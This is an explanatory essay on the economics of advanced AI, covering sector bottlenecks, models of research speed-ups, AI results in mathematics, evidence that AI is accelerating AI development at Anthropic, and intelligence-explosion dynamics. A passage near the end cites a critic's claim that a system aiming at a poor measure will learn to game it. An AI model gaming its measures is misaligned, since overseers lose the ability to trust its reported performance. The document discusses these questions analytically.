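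In the earlier example with ρ = −1, suppose one unit of compute produces a unit of intelligence, and 100 units of compute, working through robots, produce a unit of physical output. Ignoring whatever people add, the best use of 1,100 units of compute is to produce 100 units of intelligence and 10 of physical output, which gives a total output of about 18. Doubling compute to 2,200 units doubles all three quantities. Total output can therefore keep growing with compute, even though the sectors are still complements and the elasticity is still 0.5.

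Restrepo's conclusion holds whether tasks are complements or substitutes, so the disagreement with Kording and Marinescu is about more than the elasticity of substitution. They differ on whether machines can expand the physical sector as well as the intelligence sector.

In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. AI compute has been more than tripling every year and output hasn't, so the economy is still far from that stage.

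The models also give different results for wages. Kording and Marinescu write that if capital could replace all labour, wages would fall to zero. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before, because a group of workers could always work on their own and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if they have to compete with machines for something scarce, such as land. Hanson's model has diminishing returns to all inputs together, as it would if land were fixed, which helps explain why wages fall so far in his model.

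### Can machines expand the physical sector?

Kording and Marinescu expect robots to remain a constraint because they get cheaper much more slowly than AI. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. They estimate that AI prices halve every six months, a rate at which the same percentage drop would take a little over a year.

However, the price of a robot arm is a poor guide to what a robot can do. One reader of Körding's article replied that robots may be limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, in which case better AI would soon make them more useful. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a reader of Körding and Marinescu added that AI could design the robots and the factories that make them.

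To account for robots that could do some physical work, Kording and Marinescu suggest renaming the two sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain" and keeping the same equations. The ceiling then becomes much less informative, because its height depends on how much work stays in the human domain, and that amount could keep shrinking.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) falls between the two models. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, often take machines far more computation than things people find hard. Bara therefore assumes that physical tasks need much more compute than cognitive ones. Workers keep a constant share of income forever if the elasticity is one and machines can never do some essential physical task, but they eventually lose that share if machines can do every task given enough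 compute.

In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows about 22 per cent a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92. If compute instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, machines could do all the physical work after about 15 years, despite the very large gap in compute. That pace may well not last, and the ten-million-fold gap is a rough guess.

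Most of the gain from machines in American businesses since 1950 seems to have come from giving them tasks that people used to do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated nothing new since 1950 but their existing machines had improved as they actually did. The figure is rough, because they used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks were automated and when, a step they call heroic. Automating a task often meant redesigning the work, as with the combine harvester, which does not thresh grain the way a farmhand did.

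Redesign can also turn physical tasks into cognitive ones, such as when a video call replaces a business trip. Kording and Marinescu accept that this could make the sectors more substitutable over time. They suggest taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services to protect wages during the transition.

But Jones and Tonetti's model also shows why a few remaining human tasks could matter. If every task is essential, total output stays finite even when the output of all tasks but one is infinite. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links", and expect them to slow growth even after machines do most of the work. Machines that can do physical tasks also have to be built, which takes time. Körding and Marinescu report that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of about 26 months to complete. Better planning might shorten this, but builders would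 still have to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting.

### Is the elasticity above or below one?

Until machines can do most physical work, the elasticity between the sectors will still greatly affect output. Barnett estimated how American output would change if AI automated all remote work, which makes up about 34 per cent of job tasks as classified by OpenAI's GPT-4o. With 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, nearly all of them digital, output would roughly double if the elasticity were 0.5 and grow more than tenfold if it were 10. The doubling assumes that half of the displaced workers take in-person jobs. If in-person work did not increase, the CES formula would limit the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 to about 50 per cent.

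Barnett thinks the higher value is more realistic, partly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall came from people leaving the workforce. Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other. Most lie between 1 and 3, but the true value may be nearer 4 because researchers tend to publish the lower estimates.

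Neither piece of evidence is strong. The people who worked from home in 2020 mostly did the same jobs as before, which shows that their tasks were already suited to remote work, not that more accounting can make up for less bricklaying. Barnett concedes that a large share of remote-capable tasks could explain the data just as well as a high elasticity, though a larger share would also leave AI with more work to automate. Kording and Marinescu draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic, because pupils learned less in school districts that taught online. Education is also a poor proxy for physical presence, since surgeons are highly educated but work in person, while call-centre workers often have no degree but can work remotely.

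Other models assume lower values. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, but note that published estimates fall both above and below one. Their scenarios stop at 2030, largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. Kording and Marinescu need an elasticity between two whole sectors, which is not the same as one between individual tasks, so none of these figures settles its value.

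The elasticity may not have a single value. Suppose half of what people buy in a town's shops is easy to sell online and the other half is haircuts. When online shopping first gets cheaper, it replaces many visits to shops, and the elasticity looks high. Once it has replaced most of the visits it can, further price cuts barely affect demand for barbers, and the elasticity looks low. An estimate from the first stage would badly overstate the effect of a thousandfold increase.

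New technology can raise the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti show that when firms can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks, the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks. A low elasticity is therefore most plausible for the next few years, while firms work with roughly today's machines and methods, and it is a weak basis for predicting a permanent ceiling on output.

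### Does intelligence itself have diminishing returns?

The limits described so far come from what intelligence has to work with. François Chollet, an AI researcher who studies how to measure machine capability, argues that intelligence also has a limit of its own. He regards it as an efficiency, the rate at which a mind converts information into something useful, and no efficiency can exceed 100 per cent. Improving it is like polishing a ball to make it rounder, which makes hardly any difference once the ball is nearly round.

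The economics writer Noah Smith had earlier suggested why this might be so. Data contain limited information, and once a mind has extracted all of it, a better mind can do no more. If all anyone knows about a coin is that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the best possible forecaster will be right 60 per cent of the time. Chaotic systems such as the weather, which Amodei also listed as a limit, are another example. Smith thinks people may already be close to the limit at some everyday judgements, such as choosing where to have lunch.

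Chollet's argument implies that beyond some point a better AI model adds little intelligence, whereas Kording and Marinescu argue that more intelligence adds little to output when the physical sector is fixed. Their model allows for a mild version of Chollet's effect, in which ten times as much AI produces about 8.7 times as much intelligence once every intelligence task is automated.

The limit is surely real for some problems, but it may be far off for others. People were evidently not close to it in mathematics, where an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture after it had been open for 87 years. Most valuable work probably lies somewhere between a coin toss and a hard theorem.

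The available information can also grow. A forecaster who can film the coin as it leaves the thumb may do much better than 60 per cent, and a capable scientist can design a more revealing experiment. But filming and experiments take time and equipment, so the physical sector still limits this growth.

Smith thinks AI could still have large effects even if no machine ever thinks much better than the best people do, because companies can run many more copies of it and machines can take in far more data at once than people can. Some manufacturers rely on thousands of small tricks that no single employee knows all of, and an AI system connected to sensors throughout a factory might learn them and suggest improvements. Smith speculates that nature may contain useful patterns too complicated for any person to grasp, which machines could still exploit.

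Chollet accepts that machines will be faster and have better memories, but thinks people can get much of the same benefit from computers and other tools. Smith answers that a team of people still has to divide a problem into pieces small enough for each person to understand and explain to the others. A machine that can hold the whole problem in memory at once may find things the team would miss, even if it is no cleverer than any of the team's members.

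## How much does machine intelligence speed up research?

Extra intelligence should be especially valuable in research, because people need to make a discovery only once and can then use it everywhere. Amodei drew most examples of high returns to intelligence from biology but gave no way to calculate the return. Benjamin Jones (2025) provides one in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, which calculates how much faster a research team with a fixed budget makes progress as machines improve.

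### Research as a list of tasks

Jones treats research as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment, analysing the data and writing up the results. The aim is to improve some outcome Z, which can be as narrow as the efficiency of a solar cell or as broad as life expectancy. The model is

speed of progress = ζ · Z^φ · (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. The part in brackets is the CES formula again, with many tasks instead of two sectors. The bottleneck parameter θ is negative, so the tasks are complements. The lower θ is, the more the worst-performed tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1 the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-half, as in the earlier two-sector example, where infinite intelligence only doubled output.

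Besides θ, the speedup depends on γ, the automation share of research, and M, the average productivity of machines at the tasks they do. "Machines" include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. People can do every task in the model, so a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more per dollar than a person would. Machines' share of the budget is therefore never larger than their share of the tasks. For example, they might do half the tasks but account for a third of the budget.

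### Why progress follows the cost share

Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, and the machines become 1 per cent more productive. The laboratory can now get the same work from them for about 1 per cent less, which saves a third of 1 per cent of the whole budget. If it spends the saving on more of everything, research speeds up by a third of 1 per cent. Moving money between tasks after such a small change would add almost nothing, because a laboratory that already spends its money well gains as much from the last dollar on one task as on any other.

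The elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence equals machines' share of research spending. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of that spending in American and OECD figures, so Jones often uses one-third for machines. This overstates their share, since the non-labour third also includes buildings and materials.

The rule exaggerates the effect of large improvements. As machine tasks get cheaper, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on them, so each further improvement adds less. For θ = −1 and a machine cost share of s, making machines λ times as productive multiplies the speed of progress by

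1 / [1 − s·(1 − 1/√λ)]²

If s is one-third, machines ten times as productive speed up research 1.7-fold, and machines a hundred times as productive speed it up twofold. Even infinitely productive machines speed it up only 2.25-fold.

The last figure is easier to understand if we picture the tasks as steps done one after another. With θ = −1 and a well-divided budget, the machine steps take a third of the time and a third of the money. If they become instantaneous, the project takes two-thirds as long, so research is 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also no longer has to pay for those steps, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on the human steps and finish them 1.5 times as fast. Together, the two effects make research 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

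But AI does only some of the machine tasks. If it does half of them, and equipment such as microscopes does the rest no better than it does now, infinite intelligence removes only a sixth of the time and cost. The limit is then 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44.

Taking over tasks from people raises the limit much further:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Limit if all machine tasks become infinitely productive | Limit if half of today's machine tasks don't improve |
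|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |

Jones gives the figures 2.25, 1.44, 4 and 225, and the other figures follow from the same reasoning. In the bottom row, leaving half of today's machine tasks as they are eliminates more than nine-tenths of the possible gain, because almost nothing else slows research down.

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. At θ = −1, machines could not do that, however intelligent, unless they took over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now. If they took over 60 per cent, they would have to become about 100 times as productive. If they took over 80 per cent, ten times would be enough.

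Automation also does little to speed up research unless machines can do the tasks at a much lower cost than people. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and account for a third of total spending. If they then take over the remaining tasks with the same average cost advantage over people, research speeds up 2.25-fold. If they had no cost advantage, it would not speed up at all.

All these figures describe the initial increase in research speed. If φ is below one, as Bloom and colleagues' evidence on research productivity suggests, the growth rate then falls back for outcomes that grow by a percentage each year, such as productivity. The wider economy also has to combine results from different fields, so slow fields can again hold back fast ones. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

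### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The most direct evidence on θ comes from an earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated how results in hundreds of scientific and technological fields depend on the mix of people who do the work. They found that θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one.

However, that study compared people with other people. If a weak researcher hurts a team more than a strong one helps it, their contributions are complements, but slow human steps might not hold back fast machines to the same degree. A laboratory with very cheap machine intelligence might reorganise its work, for example by running thousands of simulations to choose one experiment.

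The value of θ matters most when AI takes over many tasks. If θ were −2 instead of −½, the limit would fall from about 3.4 to 1.8 with no new automation, and from about 3,400 to 58 with 90 per cent of human tasks automated.

Jones also argues from what computers have already done. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression would take an economist a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy isn't advancing thousands of times faster. In particle physics, computers have transformed some important tasks while people still do a large share of the rest. These examples are good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but weaker evidence of how strong they are, because nobody knows how slowly these fields would have moved without computers. If their questions were getting harder at the same time, computers may have helped much more than the overall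 pace suggests.

### Mathematics after the summer of 2026

Jones named pure mathematics as a field where superintelligence might multiply progress enormously, because nearly all its tasks are cognitive. Mathematicians got a test of this a year later. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI models and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Annualized, that pace is 16 times the previous single-year record of four and more than 60 times the earlier average. The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

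At θ = −1 and a machine cost share of one-third, a 60-fold gain requires machines to take over at least 80 per cent of what human researchers do. That seems to be true of proving theorems in late 2026. But the model assumes a fixed budget, and AI companies have spent heavily, so the cost per result also matters.

In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost per success was about $1,000 to $11,000. Even the top of that range is far less than a year of a mathematician's salary, though it leaves out the cost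 of training the model.

Counts of AI's results in mathematics do not support the suspicion that it mainly finds counterexamples, which would make the gain narrower than it looks. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes the progress as skewed towards such work, but Leech and colleagues report that only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

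A 60-fold speed-up on a fixed list of 100 problems cannot last long, because the list would soon run out. Some of the gain may also come from problems that needed patience and wide reading more than new ideas. The measured speed-up also depends on what counts as the outcome, Z, because mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as know which statements are true. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

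The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results so far. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he says he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some practical. Until AI can also understand and apply the ideas, human reading is the slow step. A field that produces proofs 60 times as fast may therefore advance much less than 60 times as fast, as Jones's model would predict.

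### Sciences that wait for experiments

Jones expects even superintelligence to speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly, because experiments make up so much of the work. The best-known example of this limit is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel prize. Predicting a protein's shape helps in designing a cancer drug, but it is one step among many. Researchers still have to find a compound that disrupts the cancer without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. Jones judges that AlphaFold alone hasn't sped up drug design very much.

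Jones's limits may even be too high for such fields. The 2.25-fold limit assumes that the laboratory can speed up the remaining steps by spending on them what it saves on machines. But more money can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. If money could not speed up any of the remaining steps, the first project would finish only 1.5 times as fast. A laboratory with more money could run more trials at once, but a discovery that depends on an earlier trial's result would still have to wait for that trial to finish.

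However, AlphaFold performs a single task, so it is a poor guide to what more general AI could do. A system that also chose the compounds, planned the experiments and predicted which drugs would fail could greatly reduce the number of trials researchers need to run. Each trial would still take as long, but researchers would find more working drugs per year of trials. The size of this effect is unknown, and results from mathematics are little help in estimating it, because proofs can be checked without clinical trials.

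### Inside an AI company

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but the experiments use a lot of expensive compute.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks in autumn 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the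 current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts access and free tokens from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of its algorithms. Researchers mainly improve the algorithms, so if all of the acceleration comes from better algorithms, they must be improving two to three times as fast. But finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers. If the two are equally important and the elasticity of substitution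 between them is one, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' work, so a gain of two to three times requires four to nine times as much work. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra thinks the real figure may now be around ten, although this is very uncertain.

Anthropic's employees informally report a similar gain, of about 12-fold, but METR's first trial with software developers showed that such self-reports can be wrong. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. A fourfold gain here means that AI is as useful as doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Anthropic's lines of code rose eightfold, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain.

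Cotra's calculation also depends heavily on the elasticity. If the elasticity were one-half (θ = −1) and compute for experiments were fixed, even unlimited labour could only double the pace at which algorithms improve. A larger gain would mean that researchers and compute replace each other more easily than that, or that Anthropic also used more compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for extra compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

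software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour alone would have to rise 5.3-fold to raise progress 2.5-fold. If compute rises by the same proportion as labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli estimates that counting the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to less than half. Part of this disagreement is about how to divide credit, since Anthropic would have had less use for the extra compute if AI had not supplied more ideas to test.

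Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In Jones's example, taking over a quarter of human tasks allows at most a fourfold speed-up, so a twofold gain would be within that limit. But Claude can lead a piece of work without doing all of it, and AI companies spend a much larger share of their research budgets on machines than the third that Jones assumes.

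### Intelligence that buys more intelligence

Unlike other fields, AI research produces one of its own inputs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, framed this as a question of returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much further a mind that has made itself more intelligent can improve by using the added intelligence.

The answer depends on how much faster machine intelligence, I, improves as it rises. If the rate of improvement is proportional to I, each doubling takes as long as the last, which is exponential growth. If it is proportional to I², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and I would become infinite in a finite time. If it is proportional only to the logarithm of I, growth is barely faster than linear. According to a post for CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, the design of machines may well be like this last case, because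 chess programs show diminishing returns to computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added the supply of compute to this problem. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms. Then

yearly increase in A = constant × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is compute for experiments and L is researchers' work. F combines them with an elasticity of substitution σ. As in Jones's model, φ determines whether ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most one, accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace human researchers, AI copies do most of the work in L. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so L rises with A.

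Whitfill and Wu hold the amount of compute fixed and work out when growth in A would keep accelerating:

| Elasticity between compute and researchers | Growth explodes if |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | φ + (1−g)·λ > 1, where g is the weight on compute |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

For example, suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and g is 0.5. If compute and researchers are substitutes, the sum is φ + λ = 1.1, so growth explodes. If σ is exactly one, the sum is φ + gλ = 0.8, so growth does not explode. If compute and researchers are complements, growth explodes only if φ is above one. But then even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

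They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by greatly increasing compute per researcher, compute and researchers are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above one.

But as models grow, an experiment near the frontier takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of frontier-scale experiments instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

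Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption the number of frontier experiments barely changes, so we can't tell from the data how companies would trade experiments for researchers. The data also come from a time when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu also point out that researchers may need fewer experiments if they design and choose them more carefully. If AI kept getting better at this, the bottleneck would ease, even if frontier experiments and researchers are complements.

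### Is the loop strong enough?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. Loosely, if a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, today's has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A 1 per cent improvement in AI would lead to a further 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, then to a smaller gain, and so on, and the total would never exceed about 1.25 per cent.

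Naam gives several reasons to expect a weak feedback loop. Real AI research is harder than benchmarks, impressive scores can bring much smaller practical gains, and each step forward has taken exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields, where ever more researchers produced steady growth.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that nine economists published in July 2026. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), are less confident than Naam and call their own estimates very loose and a first draft. The least certain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is also what Naam's figure depends on most. They list data, training compute, running costs and experiments among the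 possible bottlenecks, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam also saw no sign of a runaway acceleration in the data. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of AI capability, but the cause seems to have been the switch to reasoning models, whose scores improve two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new method can produce a jump like that without any feedback. METR's assessment, published five weeks after Naam's article, is harder for him to explain, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's present acceleration to AI. Even so, the pace would have to keep rising for a company to be in a runaway loop, and a single doubling from one steady pace to another does not meet that condition.

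Cotra thinks AI could keep accelerating research. If AI already lets researchers do ten days' work in one, a better model might soon let them do twenty days' work in one, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that nothing else becomes scarce. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although the evidence is mostly redacted.

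Patel expects AI research to follow the same pattern as mathematics. AI is good at tirelessly testing and recombining known ideas, which should be worth even more in AI research because an AI company cares much more about whether a new method works than whether anyone understands why. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example of recombining known ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, since many already knew about its main ingredient.

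Cindy Wu, a critic on social media, objected that most of the work is deciding what to measure, because a system that aims at a poor measure will learn to game it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This is persuasive for training on text, where researchers have relied on the first measure for years, but less so for long, open-ended jobs, where nobody has an equally reliable score. Even if Patel is right, that only means AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, and the experiments would still need compute.

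Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that intelligence cannot grow towards infinity in a finite time unless the time between generations of AI falls rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month to train and test, there can be at most twelve in a year, however much each improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation might improve on the last by a larger factor. Ord argues that economists' models have neglected both this kind of growth and the time between generations, and so make a true explosion look easier than it is.

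## Why does the way firms combine people and machines matter?

Most production functions add up the intelligence in an economy without accounting for who works with whom. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that this omits much of what determines the value of that intelligence. Benchmarks measure what one agent achieves alone, but the competitors in a market are firms. They therefore model how people and AI agents sort themselves into firms.

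Their model builds on three differences between people and AI. Skilled people are scarce, while anyone who pays for the compute can run another copy of a model. People differ in what they are good at, while copies of one model share the same strengths and weaknesses. And AI agents, unlike earlier machines, might form firms with no people in them.

### Coders, writers and coordinators

The paper's example has 14 workers. Six coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse, and two coordinators have a skill of 1 at both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

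competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

This is the CES formula with an elasticity of 0.5, so a firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, which gives it a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this combination of skills "mosaic intelligence". A team of specialists can therefore beat an AI that is better than every person working alone.

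The result depends on the two skills being complements. If each extra point of coding skill could make up for a missing point of writing skill, a coder alone would have a competence of 5, and pairing would add nothing. The model also includes only one type of AI. A firm that combined several AI models with different strengths could build its own mosaic.

### Coordination and the size of firms

Each worker also has a coordination score, which is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. In a firm of m workers with average coordination c,

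output per worker = competence × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and soon levels off. The last term is the cost of meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals. If c is below one, this cost keeps growing with the firm, so output per worker peaks at

best size = φ/(1−c) − 1

Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75, so the best size for a firm of coders and writers is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Competence does not affect the best size, because doubling everyone's skills doubles output at every size. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile, and the best size rises to 34 when c is 0.95 and 174 when c is 0.99. When c is above one, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call an AI with c above one "supercooperative".

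Firms of six coders produce 5.0 units per worker, and firms of three coders and three writers produce 13.8. A coder's wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13 when writers become available, though no coder has got any better at coding. (Wages and prices are in units of what it costs to run one copy of the AI.)

Coordinators have the lowest competence in the economy and would earn 0.70 working alone. But when a coordinator joins each of the two specialist teams, total output rises from 165 to 182, and each coordinator earns 2.41.

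### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then add AI to the example. Firms can sell in a very large market, where the price is 0.3 before AI arrives, or in a small one whose buyers want at most 200 units. Anyone can leave the industry and earn 0.25 elsewhere.

| | AI skill at each task | AI coordination | Best size of an AI firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
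| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 specialists, about 1 coordinator |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 specialists |

Minimal AGI matches the average person working alone. In a firm of seven, each copy of it produces 4.9 units, compared with 13.0 for each member of a human firm. But firms can run as many copies as they like, which lowers the price in the large market from 0.30 to 0.20. Wages fall, but nobody loses a job.

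Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks, but its firms are still no larger than seven. Coordinators move into AI firms and now earn more than specialists. As a producer, a coordinator is worth a twelfth of an AI copy, or 0.08. Better coordination adds the gap between the two scores times the natural logarithm of one plus the firm's size, about 0.19 × ln 8, or 0.39, for a total of roughly 0.48.

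Supercooperative AI has the same task skills as minimal AGI, yet a single giant AI firm takes over the large market. The small market can't absorb a giant firm's output, so human firms survive there. About half of the coordinators' work disappears because AI now coordinates better than they do.

Superintelligence, which is better than everyone at everything, also leaves the large market to one AI firm. Specialists still find work in the small market because they will work for little more than they could earn elsewhere. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes AI that has only just crossed the threshold, and they don't model further improvement.

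The wages in the table fall by up to 94 per cent, but the price of what the workers make falls by about the same proportion. At the price in the market where specialists work, their wage buys about 14 units of output in every row. Whether they become poorer therefore depends on how much of their income they spend on things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as land.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

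How firms are organised also affects how quickly people lose work. Imas and colleagues show this by raising what people can earn elsewhere to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy.

In one case, AI coordinates almost as well as a human coordinator, and its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI starts with about 4.6 specialists and gradually replaces them all by the time AI's skills reach 3.3.

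In the other case, AI's task skills stay at 4 and its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once. The best AI firm has only about 11 members at that point, so a sudden loss of jobs doesn't require a giant firm. Testing the AI's coding and writing beforehand would have shown no change.

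Reorganisation can also push wages in the opposite direction from the technology alone. In a separate example, firms grow as AI improves, which at first makes human coordinators more valuable and raises their pay. If the firms had kept the same size and staff, the coordinators' pay would have fallen throughout.

Imas and colleagues repeatedly warn that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They call their formula for firm size a little "ad hoc", and they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They also expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity to keep any one firm from growing indefinitely. The thresholds depend on the chosen numbers, so the most useful result is the distinction between competence and coordination.

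### How well do AI agents work together?

As a measure of coordination, Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Toby Ord in which output grew as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the agents therefore multiplied output by 1.4 to 1.6. With these exponents, the example's formula would limit AI firms to about two to five copies. The experiments probably understate the economic value of large teams, because they don't count the benefit of finishing sooner.

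Other studies they cite found that teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because information got lost when one agent handed work to another. Adding agents made performance 39 to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks with many dependent steps. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

One reason is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent opinions a team contains:

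effective team size = N / (1 + (N−1)·ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is how closely their answers agree, from zero to one. If ρ is 0.85, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The researchers found roughly this when thirty copies of a model debated hard multiple-choice questions. On mathematical word problems, thirty copies gave about six independent answers when they could not see one another's work, and fewer than two when they could. Among the arrangements the researchers tried, only mixing different models raised the maximum number of independent answers. However, most of the models were small, and debating one question is quite different from dividing up a large project within a firm.

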